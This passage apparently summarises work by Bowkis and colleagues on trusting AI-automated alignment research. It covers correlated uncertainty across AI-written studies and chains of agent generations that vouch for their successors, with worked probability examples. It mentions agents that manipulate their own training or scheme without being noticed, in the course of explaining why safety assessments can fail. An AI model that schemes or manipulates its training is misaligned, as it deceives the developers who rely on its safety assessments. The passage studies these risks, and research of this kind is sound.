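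Bowkis and colleagues argue that uncertainty is correlated because agents share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may connect a whole group of papers even though no two of them are correlated. The links can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

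An assessment could rely on a few key papers instead of thousands, which would make the correlations simpler. But if an agent chooses the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues say debate does not yet solve the problem either, because existing protocols combine subclaims by fairly simple rules and do not model how uncertainties are correlated. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where analysts use Bayesian networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also propose testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes.

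Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about empirical work, which resembles normal science and which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally corrected its errors, but attribute this to repeated testing. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead developers to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

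In the online discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, one commenter thought it exaggerated the danger of overconfidence. The commenter argued that people know AI-generated research contains errors, so they will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then persuade them no more than thousands of human-written ones, and the main harm would be lost productivity. Another participant replied that the difficulty of knowing how far to trust such research was indeed probably a core problem, and suggested software that displays the assumptions and datasets that studies share.

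Discounting each study separately helps but is not enough. If readers let each paper raise the odds of safety by only 10%, 100 papers treated as independent raise them nearly 14,000-fold. Readers have to apply the discount to the whole group of papers that could be wrong for the same reason.

Another commenter compared the problem with the pricing of credit before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated correlations from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable for that period, but the combined position failed when prices fell. An engineer who verifies physical AI systems replied that developers can measure how well tests cover the relevant situations. Measuring this coverage would make part of the assessment easier to supervise, though the engineer acknowledged that it would not help with combining correlated evidence.

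### Generations that vouch for their successors

In the programme Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps produce the safety assessment for the next. The first generation must not be scheming, and every later assessment must be right, so the chain is in series. Suppose each of ten assessments has a 98% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 82%. By the union bound, it is at least 80% even if they are dependent. If 98% is the chance that an assessment is right given that all earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are right is 82% without assuming independence.

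Dependence between steps can therefore cost at most two percentage points. An error in the 98% itself can cost far more.

| True chance that each assessment is right | All ten right, if independent | All ten right, under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | at least 80% |
| 95% | 60% | at least 50% |
| 90% | 35% | no guarantee |

If only one of the ten estimates is too high, with a true value of 90%, the independent figure falls from 82% to 75%. If all ten share the mistake, it falls to 35%. Shared mistakes are likely when every generation uses similar methods and learns from similar data. They are also likely to be overestimates, because developers release a system when its assessment is favourable, and so act more often on estimates that are too high than on those that are too low.

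It also matters whether mistakes share a source. Suppose each assessment is right 98% of the time if a shared theory is correct but only half the time if it is not, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each assessment is then right 93% of the time on average. Multiplying that average across ten assessments gives a 49% chance that the chain succeeds, which is too pessimistic because it counts the doubt about the theory separately at every step. The actual chance is 74%, because the failures cluster in the cases where the theory is wrong. Ignoring the doubt about the theory gives 82%, which is too optimistic.

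A record of past success would take a long time to justify 98%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who begins with no knowledge of how well a method works. After n successes in n independent trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Ten successful generations would support a 92% probability that the eleventh succeeds, and reaching 98% would take 48 successful generations. Any scheming agent that nobody had noticed would also count as a success.
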